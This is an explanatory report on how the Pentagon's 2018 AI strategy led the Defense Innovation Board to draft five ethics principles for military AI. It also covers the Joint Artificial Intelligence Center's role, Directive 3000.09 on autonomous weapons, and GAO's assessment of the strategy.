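# The Defense Innovation Board's ethics work and the Pentagon's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy

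## How the Board was asked to write ethics principles in 2018

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) wrote its first artificial intelligence (AI) strategy in 2018. That summer it also created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to carry out the strategy, and asked the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside advisers, to propose ethics principles for military AI. In October 2019 the Board proposed five principles: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

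The strategy, the Center and the request to the Board all date from a period of about six weeks in June and July 2018, shortly after thousands of Google employees objected to their company's work for the Pentagon. Outside observers have mostly attributed the request to that protest, while the Department has attributed it to a promise in its own strategy.

### The Board and the idea of an AI center

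The Board started in April 2016 on a two-year, renewable mandate, according to *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018), an article for the Defense Department's news service. The Department's 2018 Federal Register notice, *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, describes the Board's mission as giving the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense independent advice on organization, operations and technology. As a federal advisory committee, the Board must announce its meetings in advance and hold them in the open unless they touch on classified matters. Its advice is not binding. In *AI Principles*, the report that came out of the 2018 request, the Board wrote that it "does not speak for DoD" and that the Department alone would decide what to do with its advice.

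The Board's members came from well beyond the defense world. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) list ten voting members at a January 2017 session, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the retired admiral William McRaven. The chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google and executive chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. He was still technical adviser to Alphabet's board in July 2018, when the Defense Innovation Board took on the ethics work.

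The Board's first recommendations, in October 2016, included "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" inside the Department for applied research in AI and machine learning, according to *JAIC*, a note from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The note treats the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as the result of that recommendation. Schmidt was more modest in 2019, saying that the Board had "a little bit of a role" in suggesting and promoting the Center, according to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*. His account seems about right, since the Board had proposed a research body and the Department built one whose main job was to get AI into use.

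### Project Maven and the Google protest

In April 2017 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Its purpose was to turn the Department's enormous stock of data into usable intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The project developed software to help Air Force analysts review surveillance video, and Google was one of the contractors.

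Klare writes in *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use* that more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition in May 2018 asking the company to drop the project. They objected that the military would use their civilian work for its own purposes. The project's footage showed suspected terrorists and their hideouts. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) notes that Google later decided not to bid on the Department's large cloud computing contract either.

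Maven itself carried on without Google. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had led it for two years, became the first director of the new Center. (He is a different person from Patrick Shanahan, the Deputy Secretary of Defense who created the Center.)

### From the strategy to the public summary

Patrick Shanahan approved the classified strategy in June 2018. C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reported that the Department delivered it to Congress that month as an annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Department's overall statement of priorities.

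On 27 June Shanahan signed the memorandum that established the Center and placed it under the Department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy. Inside Government Contracts (2018), a law firm's blog, summarizes the four tasks the memorandum assigned. The Center was to launch large AI projects on urgent problems that the services shared, build a common stock of data and tools, strengthen partnerships with industry and others, and help develop "a governance framework and standards" for AI. Any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year had to be coordinated through the Center.

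Two weeks later, on 11 July, the Board held one of its quarterly public meetings in Mountain View, California. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at the Department's Silicon Valley outpost, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, gave a long presentation on the Center. He told the Board that the Department's focus would include "ethics, humanitarian considerations, long-term and short-term AI safety", so it was asking the Board to help develop AI principles for defense, together with "multiple stakeholders". Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018) attributes the request to the Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, while the Board's own report attributes it only to the Department's "leadership".

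In August the Department formed an informal working group on principles and ethics, with members from roughly 25 organizations, including the new Center. Schmidt gave the project to the Board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a longer companion to the main report, describes both steps. On 13 August, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which included a section on AI, became law.

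The Board formalized its review on 10 October 2018. In a closed morning session at the Pentagon, the members were due to discuss AI with Mattis, and then the principles and the Center with the Chief Information Officer. In a public session that afternoon, they approved a consultation plan. Joshua Marcuse, the Board's executive director, promised that the Board would hear from "AI skeptics, department critics and leading AI engineers" who had never worked for the Pentagon. J. Michael McQuade, a member and former United Technologies executive, said the Board's whole purpose in the exercise was to gather voices to advise the Department. The process was meant to be open, but the official notice of the meeting appeared only that day, after the Department had waived the usual 15 days' warning.

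The public summary of the strategy came out on 12 February 2019, seven months after the Board began its work. FedScoop's reporter thought the biggest piece still missing was a set of ethical principles. The Department was setting up the Center while the Board wrote them. Deasy told reporters that the Center was too urgent to wait for the Board, and Jack Shanahan said of the Board's work, "It doesn't stop us from going forward." He added that the Department already considered human judgment, lawful use and accountability from the first day of any project.

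### A deadline that moved

McCord had asked for principles "later this year", meaning 2018. The October plan instead allowed nine months, which implied completion in the summer of 2019. In January, ExecutiveGov (2019) relayed a report that the Board would present draft guidelines in June.

The Board held its first expert session at Harvard on 22 January 2019, during a partial shutdown of the federal government. It had to cancel the accompanying public hearing because the law required a notice in the Federal Register, and the office that publishes the Register had closed. Further sessions followed at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April. The subcommittee was still scheduled to present its work on the principles at the Board's meeting on 10 July 2019, according to the program in DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Holds Quarterly Public Meeting* (2019). The Defense Innovation Board's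 *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the vote on 31 October 2019 passed with all in favor.

The shutdown explains little of the delay. The Board lost one hearing to it and had dropped the 2018 date before it began. McCord's timetable seems to have been more a hope than a plan, given how many people the Board then set out to consult. The study lasted 15 months according to the Board's main report and 12 according to the supporting document, most likely because one count starts from McCord's announcement and the other from the October meeting.

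### Whether the law or the strategy came first

Section 238 of the authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy, required the Department to draw up a strategic plan for AI and name a senior official to coordinate the work. In its history of the Department's AI strategies, GAO writes that section 238 "directed the development of a detailed strategic plan" and, in the next sentence, that the Department issued the 2018 strategy. A reader would conclude that the law produced the strategy.

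The dates rule that out, because Congress received the strategy in June 2018, before the bill passed. The House passed the final bill on 26 July, the Senate passed it on 1 August, and President Trump signed it on 13 August (Thomas, 2018, *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019*). The confusion may come partly from names, since GAO uses the label "2018 DOD AI Strategy" in a footnote for the public summary, which appeared after the law.

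The June strategy came before the law, but the Department may later have counted it as the plan that section 238 required. GAO does not say that it did, and neither did the Department's witnesses in their spoken testimony on 11 December 2018, at the House Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (2019). Elise Stefanik, who chaired the session, opened by reminding the witnesses that section 238 had directed the Secretary to craft a strategic plan. Deasy testified that the Department had submitted its strategy "in parallel" with the creation of the Center in June, and that the Center's formation "dovetailed" with section 238, but he did not connect the strategy itself to that section. The bill was moving through Congress in June, so officials may have written the strategy with it in mind, but that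 is conjecture.

Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) required the senior official to help develop ethical policies for AI. In its supporting document, the Board wrote that its own work had been "in support of this NDAA mandate". That fairly describes how the work came to be useful, but the mandate cannot be why the work began, because McCord announced the assignment a month before the act became law.

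### Why the Department asked

The best-known explanation for the request is the revolt at Google. Klare (2019) gives the fullest version in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, writing that Mattis asked for the principles after the revolt because the Department's leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers and were "fearful of further resistance". He also cites a lesser pressure, the public campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Others had already linked the request to Google. In its 2018 post on the Center, Inside Government Contracts introduced the Board's task with the words "Given DoD's recent experience with Google". C4ISRNET described the Pentagon as following Google and IBM, which had published their own AI principles to reassure employees and the public.

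The timing and the choice of adviser both fit the motive Klare describes. The Department had its own lawyers and ethicists who could have written a statement of military ethics, but it went to a panel with a Silicon Valley chair, and the panel promised to invite critics. But this is inference, and Klare cites no official or document for the motive. He was well placed to judge because he took part in the Board's expert consultations, though as a fellow of the Arms Control Association, which was pressing the Board for strict human control of weapons. Officials played down companies' reluctance to work with the Department. In February 2019 Jack Shanahan told reporters that companies were enthusiastic about doing so "with very few exceptions", and Deasy said he had seen no sign that the Department was missing out. These statements are weak evidence, because officials courting those companies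 were unlikely to say otherwise.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), published after the vote, presents the Board's study as following from a strategy that called on the Department to take the lead on ethical guidelines for AI. That account was written 15 months after the event and could be hindsight. A statement from July 2018 is stronger evidence. In C4ISRNET's coverage of McCord's announcement, a Department spokesperson listed what the strategy emphasized, including "the Department's commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety". Only the classified text existed then, so the commitment was already in the strategy when McCord spoke, and the Department did not add it to the public summary afterwards to match work the Board already had under way.

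The spokesperson's statement does not establish that the commitment led to the assignment. In the remarks C4ISRNET quoted, neither the spokesperson nor McCord said that the strategy called for outside advice, or for this Board's. Ferdinando's article on the July meeting, written for the Department's own news service, covers McCord's talk on the Center at some length but omits the request for ethics principles, which is a small piece of evidence that the request was not mainly a public relations exercise.

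The two explanations are compatible. The Department's commitment to lead on ethics gave it a reason to want principles, and the trouble with Google explains why it wanted them that summer, from people whom engineers might trust. The explanations may also be linked, because the strategy reached Congress in June, after the May petition, and the protest could have shaped its language on ethics. The strategy is classified, and settling the question would require its drafting history.

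## What the strategy promised on ethics and safety

The classified strategy is still not public, so people outside government have to rely mainly on two documents to learn what the Department of Defense promised. One is the 17-page public summary of February 2019, subtitled *Harnessing AI to Advance Our Security and Prosperity*. The other is a 2022 audit by GAO, which read both versions.

### A plan for faster adoption

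The strategy's purpose, according to the first sentence of the summary, is to "accelerate the adoption of AI". The Department justifies this by arguing that other nations, "particularly China and Russia", are investing heavily in military AI and that this threatens to erode American advantages and destabilize the international order. It says that if the United States fails to adopt AI, the results will be obsolete systems, weaker cohesion among allies, less access to markets and a lower standard of living, but it offers no similar list of consequences for adopting AI too fast.

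The strategy has five lines of effort. Under the first four, the Department would use AI for important missions, build a shared stock of data and tools so that units could experiment on their own, train and recruit an AI workforce, and form partnerships with companies, universities and allies. The fifth is ethics. The order probably means little, because the chapter on ethics is about as long as any other, while the shared data and tools get no chapter. The Department also makes its main ethical promise, to set out principles for the lawful and ethical use of AI, three times in the summary.

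Ethics and speed are still hard to reconcile. The Department praises "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale" in the chapter on the workforce. Charlotte Stanton, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, saw "an obvious tension" between such rapid experimentation and the slow work of developing ethical principles, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley*. Small, early failures arguably let engineers find faults before a system reaches a battlefield, but the summary contains no rule for cases where an ethical concern would delay a project. Officials also told reporters that the Center was not waiting for the principles.

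### The six actions

The ethics chapter opens with general commitments to obey the law and uphold the nation's values, then describes six actions. The Department sets no deadline, budget or measure of success for any of them. It also rarely specifies who is responsible, since the subject of nearly every sentence is "we" or "the Department".

The first action is "Developing AI principles for defense". The Department promises to "articulate its vision and guiding principles" for AI ethics and safety, and to consult widely. This is the easiest of the six actions to check, because the Department either publishes principles or does not. But articulating principles only means stating them, and beyond a promise to "adopt policies as necessary", the summary contains nothing on whom they would bind or what would happen to a project that broke them.

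The Department promises to fund research on safer AI systems, which would have fewer accidents, behave less unexpectedly, minimize bias and resist hacking and spoofing (inputs that an adversary designs to fool a system). It will consider the "emergent effects" that can arise when two or more systems interact, as military systems often will. It also promises new methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and works in use. The research agenda is serious, but it doesn't set a level of reliability that a system must reach before it is used.

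The Department also promised to keep funding "explainable AI", meaning systems whose users can understand the basis of an output and so judge how far to trust it. A box in the summary describes this research, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was already funding as part of a campaign called AI Next.

Under "Promoting transparency in AI research", the Department offers an open dialogue and an international research agenda on ethics and safety to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". The concern seems to be that militaries might misread one another. The passage does not commit the Department to disclose which AI systems it uses or how well they perform.

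The heading "Advocating for a global set of military AI guidelines" is also more ambitious than the text below it. The Department promises to talk with other militaries, companies, academics and allies, to explain its vision of ethical military AI, and to keep following the law of war. The text mentions no forum in which countries might agree on guidelines, although the United States had taken part in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. The closest thing to a result is probably the political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy that the State Department issued in November 2023. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

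The last action, using AI to reduce civilian casualties, is a use for AI rather than a limit on it. The Department "will seek opportunities" to give commanders better awareness and more tools for protecting non-combatants. The US government had already argued in a March 2018 white paper that automated targeting could strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Larry Lewis, who directed an AI center at the research organization CNA, told Axios that the summary took "a very strong stance" that AI has virtuous uses in war. The commitment is weak, however, because the Department gives no baseline for civilian harm against which anyone could judge its progress.

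### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

The chapter cites only one existing Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that a human has selected. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyber operations. It therefore excludes much of what the strategy was meant to speed up, such as forecasting when aircraft parts will fail, and seems to exclude Project Maven's video analysis, so it could not stand in for general principles on AI.

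Its central rule is that designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other provisions give the rule some substance:

- The military must test the weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt.
- A weapon must complete an attack within the time its operators intended, or else break it off or ask a human for input.
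- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.
- The people who authorize or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Some weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are autonomous systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. Human-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they do not select people as targets. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary can waive every requirement of this senior review except the legal one. The public summary describes the testing, training and interface rules but leaves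 out the senior review and the waiver.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the talks in Geneva that August, says the key issue is ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The research service adds that human judgment does not mean manual control. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the directive does not require them to approve each shot. It also does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

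There is a practical case for this flexibility, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles may have no time to approve each interception. But it is hard for a weapon to fail a standard that varies so much. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Department for repeating the phrase without clarifying it in that year's reissue of the directive. The criticism seems fair because, without a definition, much depends on the officials who review each weapon, and the waiver lets the Department skip most of that review when the need is urgent.

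The phrase is still in use. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in a draft defense bill that would make it a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That month the president issued a memorandum directing the Department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the think tank CSIS.

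### The Board's absence from the summary

The public summary does not mention the Board. In the passage on principles, the Department promises only to consult "a wide range of experts and advisors" from universities, the private sector and other countries. That group could include the Board and the people it later consulted. The Defense Innovation Unit, where Brendan McCord worked, appears in two boxes in the summary, but it is a separate body from the Board.

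The Department could have mentioned the Board in the summary, since by February 2019 the Board had been at work for seven months. The omission may only mean that the summary kept to the June 2018 text, which came before the Department's request to the Board in July. Either way, the summary does not support the claim that the strategy gave the Board its mandate, which came from that request. The Department promised principles and consultation in the summary but did not say who would draft the principles. It was to "articulate" them itself, which gave it the final say and meant the Board could only propose them.

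Still, the request and the strategy were closely connected. The words McCord used in July 2018 to describe the Department's focus reappear almost unchanged in the ethics chapter, as "ethics, humanitarian considerations, and both near- and long-term AI safety". He also asked for help with AI principles for defense, which is the title of the first action. McCord was most likely drawing on the classified strategy, then a month old, though the summary could have borrowed from his presentation instead. If he was drawing on the strategy, the Department was asking the Board to help with a task already in it, even if the strategy had not assigned that task to anyone. The classified text may mention the Board, but there is no public evidence that it does.

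### GAO's rating of the full strategy

GAO rated the strategy, which is classified Secret, and its public summary as one document. GAO's ten criteria were seven elements of a comprehensive strategy, taken from its earlier work, and three principles from federal internal control standards. Two analysts scored the text, a third reviewed their scores without knowing who had given them, and the three discussed any differences until they agreed. The strategy fully met four criteria and partly met six.

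| Criterion | Rating | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Full | Discusses the strategy's main purpose |
| Problem, scope and method | Partial | Covers the problem and scope, but not how the Department developed the strategy |
| Goals and objectives | Full | Includes overall goals and desired results |
| Activities, milestones and measures | Partial | Has milestones and measures for only some activities |
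| Resources and investments | Partial | Discusses resources in general, but not the types needed |
| Roles and coordination | Partial | Describes the Center's roles, but not in carrying out the strategy |
| External factors | Partial | Covers adversaries' progress, but not factors such as technological challenges |
| Ethical values | Full | Includes military ethics and AI safety as a strategic area |
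| Workforce | Full | Includes the workforce as a strategic area |
| Risk | Partial | Lists AI-related risks, but no mitigation or response |

GAO's full mark for ethical values means less than it seems to. The criterion is whether an organization's leaders demonstrate a commitment to integrity and ethical values, which applies to any federal agency and is not specific to AI. The only reason GAO gives for the mark is that ethics and safety form one of the strategy's main areas, so the Department could have earned it with a much thinner chapter.

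GAO presumably gave the strategy a low rating for risk because it had no plan for dealing with the risks it listed, although it did promise research on accidents and better testing. An official at the Center could not explain the omission, because the Chief Information Officer had developed the strategy before the Center existed. GAO also examined nine related strategies and plans that the Department produced later. None fully covered risk, and five left it out.

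The classified strategy presumably contains the milestones that GAO found for some activities, since the public summary has almost none. GAO does not specify which activities have milestones, so the classified strategy could include a deadline for the ethics principles. GAO found no account in either version of how the Department developed the strategy, so releasing the full text would probably not settle whether the Google protest influenced its language on ethics.

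The ratings measure what the strategy contains, not whether the Department kept its promises. In November 2023 the Department replaced the 2018 strategy with a new one, and GAO closed its recommendation that future AI strategies include all ten characteristics. GAO did this because the new strategy included the four principles of its AI accountability framework (data, governance, performance and monitoring), which it saw as overlapping with the original criteria.

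## What the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had to do about ethics

The Center was the main body responsible for carrying out the strategy, so keeping the promise to lead on ethics and safety was partly its job. Its instructions came from the memo that created it in June 2018, section 238 of the defense authorization act that August, and the public summary of February 2019. They mostly gave it a supporting role, helping others write ethics policy.

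### The Center's instructions

Patrick Shanahan raised ethics in the first paragraph of the June memo. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) quotes him as writing that the Department must pursue AI with "boldness and alacrity while ensuring strong commitment to military ethics and AI safety". The reporter had no doubt that Shanahan was thinking of the argument over Project Maven. The memo also made Maven, which Google's employees had objected to, the Center's first major project.

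The memo's "overarching goal" was faster delivery of AI, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018). Of the Center's four tasks, the closest to ethics was helping to develop a governance framework and standards. Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, had 30 days to propose the first projects, and work on them was to start by late September, but Breaking Defense mentions no deadline for the framework.

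Section 238 made the commitment a legal duty for the senior official who would coordinate AI work. That official had to "work with appropriate officials to develop appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies" for AI in "operational situations". *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018), a blog post by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this duty alongside others meant to speed up the development and fielding of AI.

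The duty is fairly easy to meet because the clause sets no deadline, leaves the content of the policies open, and does not require anyone to wait for them before using a system. Congress was stricter about research. It gave the official one year to complete a study of advances in AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018). The think tank CNAS (2018) thought that section 238 "aligns nicely" with the new Center but gave the Department a broader research mandate than the memo did.

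The Department said in the public summary that the Center would "facilitate" policy, governance, ethics and safety. In *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that March, Jack Shanahan (2019) likewise wrote that the Center would facilitate plans, policies and standards, including those that would help the United States lead in AI that was "robust, resilient, ethical, and secure". He wrote that the Center was "working closely" with the Board on the principles, to encourage a broad discussion and provide input. The Center was contributing to the Board's work at that stage but had not been put in charge of it.

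### How the Board tied its work to the law

In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board identified the senior official in section 238 as the Center's director. It reasoned that, as an advisory committee to the Secretary, it had been supporting the director's mandate.

The clause on ethics does not mention the Board. It refers only to "appropriate officials", and the Board's members were outside advisers. The Board also quoted section 238's requirements for coordinating AI work and defining AI, but cited no passage that mentioned the Board. It surely would have cited one if it existed, so the connection is the Board's own interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable, since nothing in the clause prevents an official from using outside advice.

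The date when the director took on the duty is less clear. The Secretary had a year, until 13 August 2019, to designate the official. GAO and the Board both identify the official as the Center's director, but neither gives a date for the designation. In his March 2019 testimony, Jack Shanahan wrote that the Center's founding supported the implementation of section 238 and that officials had used the section's language to help frame the Center's roles, but he did not describe himself as the designated official. By October the Board was describing the director that way, so the designation probably came between March and October, perhaps close to the August deadline.

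The Center had no director until the Senate confirmed the first one in December 2018, so the Board could not make its legal argument until well after its work had begun. But the connection was useful, because section 238 legally required someone inside the Department to work on turning the Board's advice into policy.

### Committees, staff and money

The Center and the Chief Information Officer set up an AI Executive Steering Group, an AI Working Group beneath it and, by November 2021, nine subcommittees. These bodies were the main formal way of meeting Section 238's requirement that the designated official regularly bring together officials from across the Department.

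The first version of the AI Governance Plan is dated May 2020, almost two years after the June 2018 memo, although GAO lists it as the "2018" plan. Center officials said it was meant to provide a path for implementing the strategy. In June 2020, the Department's Inspector General recommended that the director establish a governance framework that included a standard definition of AI and a way to account accurately for AI projects. By July 2021, officials had told GAO that they had closed or resolved the recommendations.

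A policy on AI needs a definition of AI to determine which systems it covers, and Section 238 gave the Secretary a year to settle one. A memo signed by the Center's director in March 2020, about seven months after that deadline, recorded that the steering group had approved the definition in the 2018 strategy: the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The group kept this wording even though the Defense Innovation Board had criticized it in October 2019 for treating human intelligence as the benchmark and had offered a broader definition based on information processing.

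The Center also hired people to work on ethics. Alka Patel became its head of AI ethics policy, and a small team ran pilot programs in ethics training, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Works on Guidance for AI Ethical Principles Implementation*. The Center planned to write a guide within six months on how to apply the five principles. Jane Pinelis, its head of testing and evaluation, said her staff had tried to build ethics into "every piece" of that process. After the Department adopted principles in February 2020, the Center led the effort to put them into practice under the label "responsible AI", according to Stanley-Lockman's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*. In 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks told the Center's director to coordinate that work through a new council, Defense One (2021) reported.

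The Center's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021. GAO does not report how much of this money went to ethics. In December 2018 the whole Center had about 30 people.

The Center's authority over other parts of the Department grew more slowly than its budget. It coordinated the Department's larger AI projects, but Jack Shanahan told the Senate that it would not control how the services ran or funded them. It would check, for example, that project teams followed a common governance framework and tested their systems rigorously. This role was useful but gave the Center little power to stop a project that a service wanted to continue.

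The Center also lacked a full list of the projects its policies were supposed to cover. Its April 2021 inventory for Congress listed 685 project and budget accounts with AI-related activities, but left out classified work and anything paid for with operations and maintenance funds. Officials could not estimate how much was missing. The Center planned to fill these gaps later, but GAO found that it had no high-level plan covering everything this would require. Some of the most sensitive uses of AI are presumably classified, so leaving them out was a serious problem for ethics as well as budgeting.

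### Speed and ethics in one office

An office that has to deliver AI quickly has a reason to prefer ethics policies that don't delay its projects. If the Center found a system unsafe, it might have to report slower progress on its main task. The Department could have given the ethics work to an office that didn't have to deliver AI, which would have been more independent but further from the engineers.

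Officials talked mostly about speed when they described the Center at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 11 December 2018. Deasy's spoken testimony focused on delivering AI quickly, scaling it up and recruiting talent. Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, told members that "AI is all about speed". Ethics came up only once, when James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed it among the topics for a new national commission on AI. No member asked who would write the policies that section 238 required, and neither witness mentioned the Board, which had been working on principles for five months. The hearing lasted only an hour, so it is weak evidence about the Center's daily work, but Congress was evidently not pressing the Center on ethics.

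Safety got more attention, at least as an engineering problem. Porter warned that current systems could not explain their results, which made them hard to trust, and that adversaries could fool them. She described how Berkeley researchers had put tape on a stop sign and caused an AI system to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. But DARPA was mainly responsible for the research to fix such weaknesses, and was spending $2 billion over five years on its AI Next campaign. The Center was to find out how well existing tools worked in operations and report the results to the researchers.

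Officials have generally denied that the Department had to choose between the two aims. Hicks wrote in her 2021 memo that a "trusted ecosystem" would improve military capabilities and give troops and the public more confidence, Defense One reported. The memo's basic tenets, in the Department of Defense text, include "warfighter trust", to be earned through training and testing. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, said he did not believe "for a minute" that the Department had to sacrifice ethics and safety to compete, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, went furthest. After the Center had ceased to exist, he said in Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024) that security and trustworthiness would "enable us to move faster, not slow us down".

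There is much truth in this. Google had left Maven over an ethical objection, so the Department had already lost a supplier through distrust. Larry Lewis of CNA told Breaking Defense in 2018 that the June memo's prominent discussion of ethics and safety would be important for working with industry and universities. Safety and trust probably fit together best in testing, because a test that finds a dangerous fault also gives users a reason to trust the repaired system.

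The argument works less well for a system that its users already trust. Suppose commanders like a targeting tool and it performs well in tests, but a reviewer thinks it leaves too little to human judgment. Delaying the tool would not speed its adoption, so the reviewer would be asking the Center to give up some speed for ethics. The officials' reply does not cover that case. GAO's audit can't show how the Center handled such conflicts, because it examined strategies, inventories and collaboration, not whether ethical concerns had changed any project.

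The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 gave the Center its own authority to buy technology, up to $75 million through fiscal year 2025. A CNAS researcher said this would affect the Center's "speed and flexibility", according to Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021). The act also called for an assessment of the Department's ability to buy AI that companies had developed ethically and responsibly. It required the Center to explain in its twice-yearly reports how it was contributing to AI standards, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The act also moved the director out from under the Chief Information Officer to report directly to the Deputy Secretary.

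### Who holds the duties now

On 8 December 2021 Hicks ordered the creation of a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office would succeed the Center and also take in the Department's data and digital services teams. The new office began limited operations in February 2022. In March a senior Center official told GAO that the Department intended to close the Center formally by the end of the fiscal year in September.

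The section 238 duties appear to have passed to the new officer. The clearest recent evidence is a proposed change to the section, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which refers to the officer's existing authority under the section and would require a report on how well the officer had carried out those duties. The Board had cited the ethics duty as item H of a list in subsection (c). That list now seems to be in subsection (d), and the amendment would leave item H unchanged.

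Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, submitted the proposal in June 2026. Most of it concerns artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields. It would also require the officer to set measurable benchmarks and milestones for every duty in subsection (d), including the ethics duty, for which the 2018 clause has no test of success. The House Rules Committee decides which of these proposals reach a vote, and there is no public sign that this one became law.

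Responsibility for writing ethics policy is also separate from responsibility for what happens when the military uses AI. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, makes agency leaders and commanders accountable for AI used under their authority, according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). Rocco writes in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that the memorandum directs agencies to adopt AI faster while updating their policies on its use, much as Patrick Shanahan asked the Center to do in his 2018 memo.

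## The Board's report and what the Department did with it

On 31 October 2019 the Board approved five principles for military AI and 12 recommendations for putting them into practice. The Department adopted the principles four months later, with some changes to the wording. It was slower and less consistent in acting on the recommendations.

### How the Board ran the study

The Department had promised in the strategy to consult widely, and the Board did so. According to its main report, the Board held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, and received almost 200 pages of public comments, over 15 months. More than 100 experts contributed, including winners of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. According to the supporting document, the Department's informal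 working group met 13 times and included officials from partner countries.

Before the vote, the Board also tested the principles to see how they held up against realistic policy problems and current intelligence on AI in warfare. It held a classified "red team" session, in which participants attack a proposal to find its weaknesses, and a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through scenarios. Outsiders can't judge how rigorous the classified session was.

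### The five principles

The Board meant the principles to cover combat and non-combat systems alike. In its version, the Department's use of AI should be:

- Responsible: people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how the systems work and can audit their methods, data and design.
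- Reliable: each system has a clearly defined use, and the Department tests its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life.
- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut down one that misbehaves.

These principles added to existing law and military ethics, which the Board thought must remain the foundation. In the supporting document, the Board warned that some principles might override others, depending on the context.

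### How the report matches the strategy

Four of the six actions in the strategy's ethics chapter have a reasonable counterpart in the Board's report, although the Board did not organize its report around the six.

| Action in the strategy | Closest match in the Board's report | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Set out AI principles | The five principles; making them official policy (1) and checking that projects apply them (10) | Close |
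| Fund research and testing for safer AI | "Reliable"; performance benchmarks (7), better testing (8) and a university research project (11) | Close |
| Fund explainable AI | "Traceable"; research on making AI results reproducible (6) | Partial |
| Promote transparency in research | An annual conference with outside voices (12) | Partial |
| Advocate global military guidelines | Research on competition and deterrence, including commitments between nations (5) | Weak |
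| Use AI to reduce civilian casualties | No recommendation | None |

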